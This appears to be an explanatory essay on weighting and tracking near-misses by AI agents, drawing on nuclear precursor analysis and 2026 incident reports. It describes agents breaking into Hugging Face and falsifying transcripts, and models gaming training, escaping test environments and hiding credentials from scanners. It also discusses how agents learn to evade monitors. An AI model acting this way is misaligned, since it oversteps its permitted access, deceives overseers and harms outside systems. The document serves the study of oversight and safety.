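Damage to a reactor core is too rare for regulators to learn from accidents alone. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a program to identify accident precursors, events at power plants that could have led to core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its backup generators is out of service. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that this would have led to core damage. They treat equipment that failed in the real event as failed, but give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might not have worked that day.

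The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the Commission's analysts put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, as much as 6,000 precursors at the lower threshold combined.

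An operator of agents can calculate a weighted count in the same way:

$$W = \sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that near-miss $i$ would have led to serious harm. This differs from a severity rating, which grades how bad the harm would have been.

Suppose an operator's agents sometimes try to delete production data without authorization. A guard misses 17% of these attempts, and 10% of the data has no other copy. A blocked deletion gets a weight of 0.17 × 0.1, or 0.017. A deletion that ran but did no lasting harm gets a weight of 0.1, because the guard failed and only the copy prevented the loss. Suppose also that one in 1,000 deployments without a safety check causes a serious outage.

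| Near-miss | Weight of each | Number in March | Number in April | Total weight in March | Total weight in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion blocked by the guard | 0.017 | 30 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Deletion that ran, with the data restored from a copy | 0.1 | 6 | 16 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Deployment without its safety check | 0.001 | 200 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| All | | 236 | 156 | 1.31 | 2.06 |

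The number of near-misses fell by a third, but their total weight rose by more than half. The guard let through 16 of 36 deletions, so its miss rate is very likely above 17% now, and the true rise in weight is probably larger.

The agents attempted 36 deletions in each month, so in this respect they hadn't drifted. The risk rose because the guard got worse. A weighted count measures the risk from the agent and its safeguards together, so it can't replace the plain count of unauthorized acts for measuring drift.

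The weighted count is more useful for comparing months than for predicting how many accidents will happen, because it counts the same danger twice, once in the deletions the guard blocked and again in those it missed. The weights for deletions in March add up to 1.1, but with these failure rates, 36 attempts would cause 36 × 0.17 × 0.1, or about 0.6 permanent losses on average.

The probabilities are also much harder to estimate for agents than for reactors. Nuclear analysts have detailed plant models and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Most operators of agents would have to guess, and a wrong guess about one heavily weighted type of near-miss can change the trend. A blocked agent may look for another way to reach its goal, so the weight of a blocked action should include the chance that the agent works around the block.

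### How a lucky escape can encourage risk

A near-miss can also make people less careful. In an experiment that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more favorably than the one whose mission failed, even though both had made the same decisions.

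In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage. The near-misses seem to have made the risk feel smaller.

The wording of a near-miss report also affects how people respond. In later experiments about hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after hearing that an earlier storm had left their home untouched. The effect disappeared when the description included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree fallen on a neighbor's car. A near-miss report about an agent should therefore describe what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. For example, it could say "only the guard prevented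 the loss of the customer database" instead of "the guard blocked a deletion," which sounds like a success.

van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026), in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, report a similar reaction among investors. They cite a study in which investors valued a company's shares more highly after it narrowly escaped a ransomware attack than when there had been no attack at all. This could be reasonable if the escape showed that the defenses were good, but it would be a mistake if the company was merely lucky. They also note that organizations often struggle to turn early warnings into safety improvements.

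### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after about two months of earlier signs. The agents were in training and evaluation, not in use by customers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and its accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

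| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | An agent in training leaves a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. | None reported |
| Late May | Agents gain internet access they weren't meant to have. An internal team notices this and an agent's use of the message board. | None reported |
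| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation that is using the store as a message board. | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes the store unavailable. Responders find that someone has taken over its administration. | OpenAI takes the store offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it |
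| July 7 | | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. | None reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. | None reported |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they connect it to the break-in. | OpenAI stops the evaluations |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and had access to over a thousand transcripts. Their investigation did not cover the earlier signs from training or how OpenAI responded, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

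The case fits the common cause hypothesis well. The agent that left the note in May needed a file it couldn't reach. In July, the agents were working on an evaluation of 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In both months, agents that couldn't complete their tasks looked for other ways to succeed and used the same store to do it.

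The July repairs dealt mostly with the store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes it knew agents had abused, and limited what agents could request. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the evaluations resumed. Although this is easier to see in hindsight, a root cause analysis in May might have led to stronger changes, such as removing impossible tasks or stopping agents from writing where others could read.

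Information about the signs also failed to reach the leaders in charge of the July response. They did not know that the message board existed or understand its importance, even though the internal team had seen it in late May and responders had described it again on June 27. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes in its post that they "should have".

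The takeover of the store was already serious enough to require a full investigation before work resumed. If the operator had listed any case of an agent gaining administrator rights without permission as a sentinel event, responders would not have had to decide whether the takeover was a warning of something worse.

### Constant in number, rising in severity

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, had risen sharply.

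A chart of all unauthorized messages would therefore have shown little or no drift, while a chart of only the serious ones would have shown a rise. That rise probably began from a very low level, since OpenAI had to plot the serious messages on an expanded scale. This is good evidence for tracking events above a fixed severity separately, but it comes from a single training run, and OpenAI knew what to look for.

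Another measure would have given a warning without grading severity. During the same kind of review, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the permitted solution. Whether near-misses predict an incident can therefore depend on which ones an operator counts. An operator who tries many categories after an incident will probably find one that rose beforehand, so it is best to choose the categories in advance.

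OpenAI estimates that its present monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company used the incident to improve the monitor, so the estimate is partly a test on familiar cases. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor would have paged staff about other activity in the same weeks. At the time of the incident, it already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they didn't run on these evaluations. A day's warning is useful, but the internal team had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in.

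### Signs that developers acted on

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added more and more caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version that hadn't learned these behaviors, and changed the training tasks that had caused them.

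None of this had harmed anyone, and an operator might reasonably have dismissed notes in code comments as a quirk. Acting meant losing only three days of training and doing whatever work the changes to the tasks required. We don't know whether the model would have done anything worse without these steps. The rollback didn't prevent every later problem, since other Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

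Anthropic has since tested whether cheating in training can lead to more serious misbehavior. Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems belonging to other companies. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models did.

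This is better evidence for a common cause than the studies of railways and mines, because the researchers introduced the suspected cause themselves and compared the model before and after. But another model simulated all the results of the agent's actions, and the training concentrated flaws that would normally be rarer. The experiment shows that cheating in training can lead to serious misbehavior, but not how often it does or how much cheating should worry an operator.

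OpenAI also acted on early signs with the long-running model that prompted the company to start checking whole trajectories. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes what the model did while only a limited number of staff had access. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions and posted the results on a public site. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognize it.

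OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It also added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before the post and reported no serious circumvention in that time.

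In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The damage would have been limited to one machine, so a low rating may be fair. But neither the agent nor the monitor prevented the damage, so an operator should give a near-miss like this more weight than a similar command that a safeguard blocked.

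The two OpenAI cases probably turned out differently in part because staff learned of the problems in different ways. The long-running model had few users and was closely monitored, and someone could withdraw it. Signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared across separate training and evaluation runs, and different teams saw them. OpenAI has since given its responders clearer duties, including the 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

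### Warnings that came to nothing

An investigator who works backward from a disaster will nearly always find warnings. To know how well such warnings predict disasters, the investigator also has to count the ones that weren't followed by a disaster.

| | Serious incident | No serious incident | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early alert | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| No early alert | 1 | 792 | 793 |

Only 9 of the 207 runs with an alert (about 4%) led to an incident, so staff who let such a run continue would be right 96% of the time. In hindsight, the staff who ignored the alerts before incidents look careless, because 9 of the 10 incidents came after an alert.

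The alert is still useful, because a run with an alert is about 34 times as likely to lead to an incident as a run without one. At the costs assumed in the earlier example of an agent breaking into another company's systems, pausing is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1%. Staff should therefore pause all 207 runs with alerts, even though nearly every pause will be unnecessary.

OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to fill in such a table for alerts like the one on June 27. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the decision to continue was unreasonable or only unlucky. Successful interventions are also hard to judge from outside, because companies are more likely to describe a pause that seems wise than one in which they found nothing.

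Acting on warnings also makes it harder to tell whether they predict incidents. If the operator pauses and repairs every run that triggers an alert, few of those runs will lead to an incident. The alerts may then look like poor predictors, even though staff prevented the incidents. The operator should therefore record each intervention and what the responders thought would have happened without it. Replaying the run in an isolated environment can sometimes test that judgment.

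Even with careful records, a single operator will rarely have enough serious incidents to measure how well near-misses predict them. Yorio and Moore had 13 years of data from a whole industry and still found only weak effects for most types of event. Developers could get a usable sample sooner by pooling their near-misses and incidents, provided they also share the near-misses that no serious incident followed.

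### When the count becomes a training target

Near-misses lose much of their value as a warning if a developer trains the agent to avoid triggering alerts. The number of alerts falls whether the agent learns to behave better or learns to do the same things in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

Suppose an agent commits 1,000 unauthorized acts a month. Monitor A flags 80% of them, and the developer penalizes the agent for every flag. Monitor B flags 50%, and the developer never uses it in training.

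| | Before training | After, if the agent behaves better | After, if it learns to evade monitor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized acts | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Flags from monitor A | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Flags from monitor B | 500 | 125 | 500 |

Monitor A's flags fall by three-quarters in both cases, so only monitor B can distinguish them. This works only if the two monitors don't miss the same kinds of behavior.

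Experiments have produced this kind of evasion. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote about it less, so the monitor caught less of it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning for this reason, but in spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so.

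In the Hugging Face attack, agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them to check how each task had been solved. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

Developers need to act on what their monitors find, because an agent that keeps getting rewarded for bad behavior will learn more of it. Anthropic fixes flawed tasks so that cheating no longer earns reward. It also modified the classifier that monitors its riskier training tasks so that the model isn't rewarded for evading it. OpenAI plans to expand its use of models that grade behavior during training, including for signs of unsafe actions. Both companies will need monitors that play no part in training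 if they want to know whether a fall in alerts reflects a fall in bad behavior.

Operators who only use agents can cause a milder version of the problem. If a team tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the fewest alerts, it may pick the safest prompt, or one that makes the agent describe its actions in ways the monitor is less likely to flag. Before adopting the new prompt, the team should have people read a random sample of unflagged runs from both it and the old prompt.
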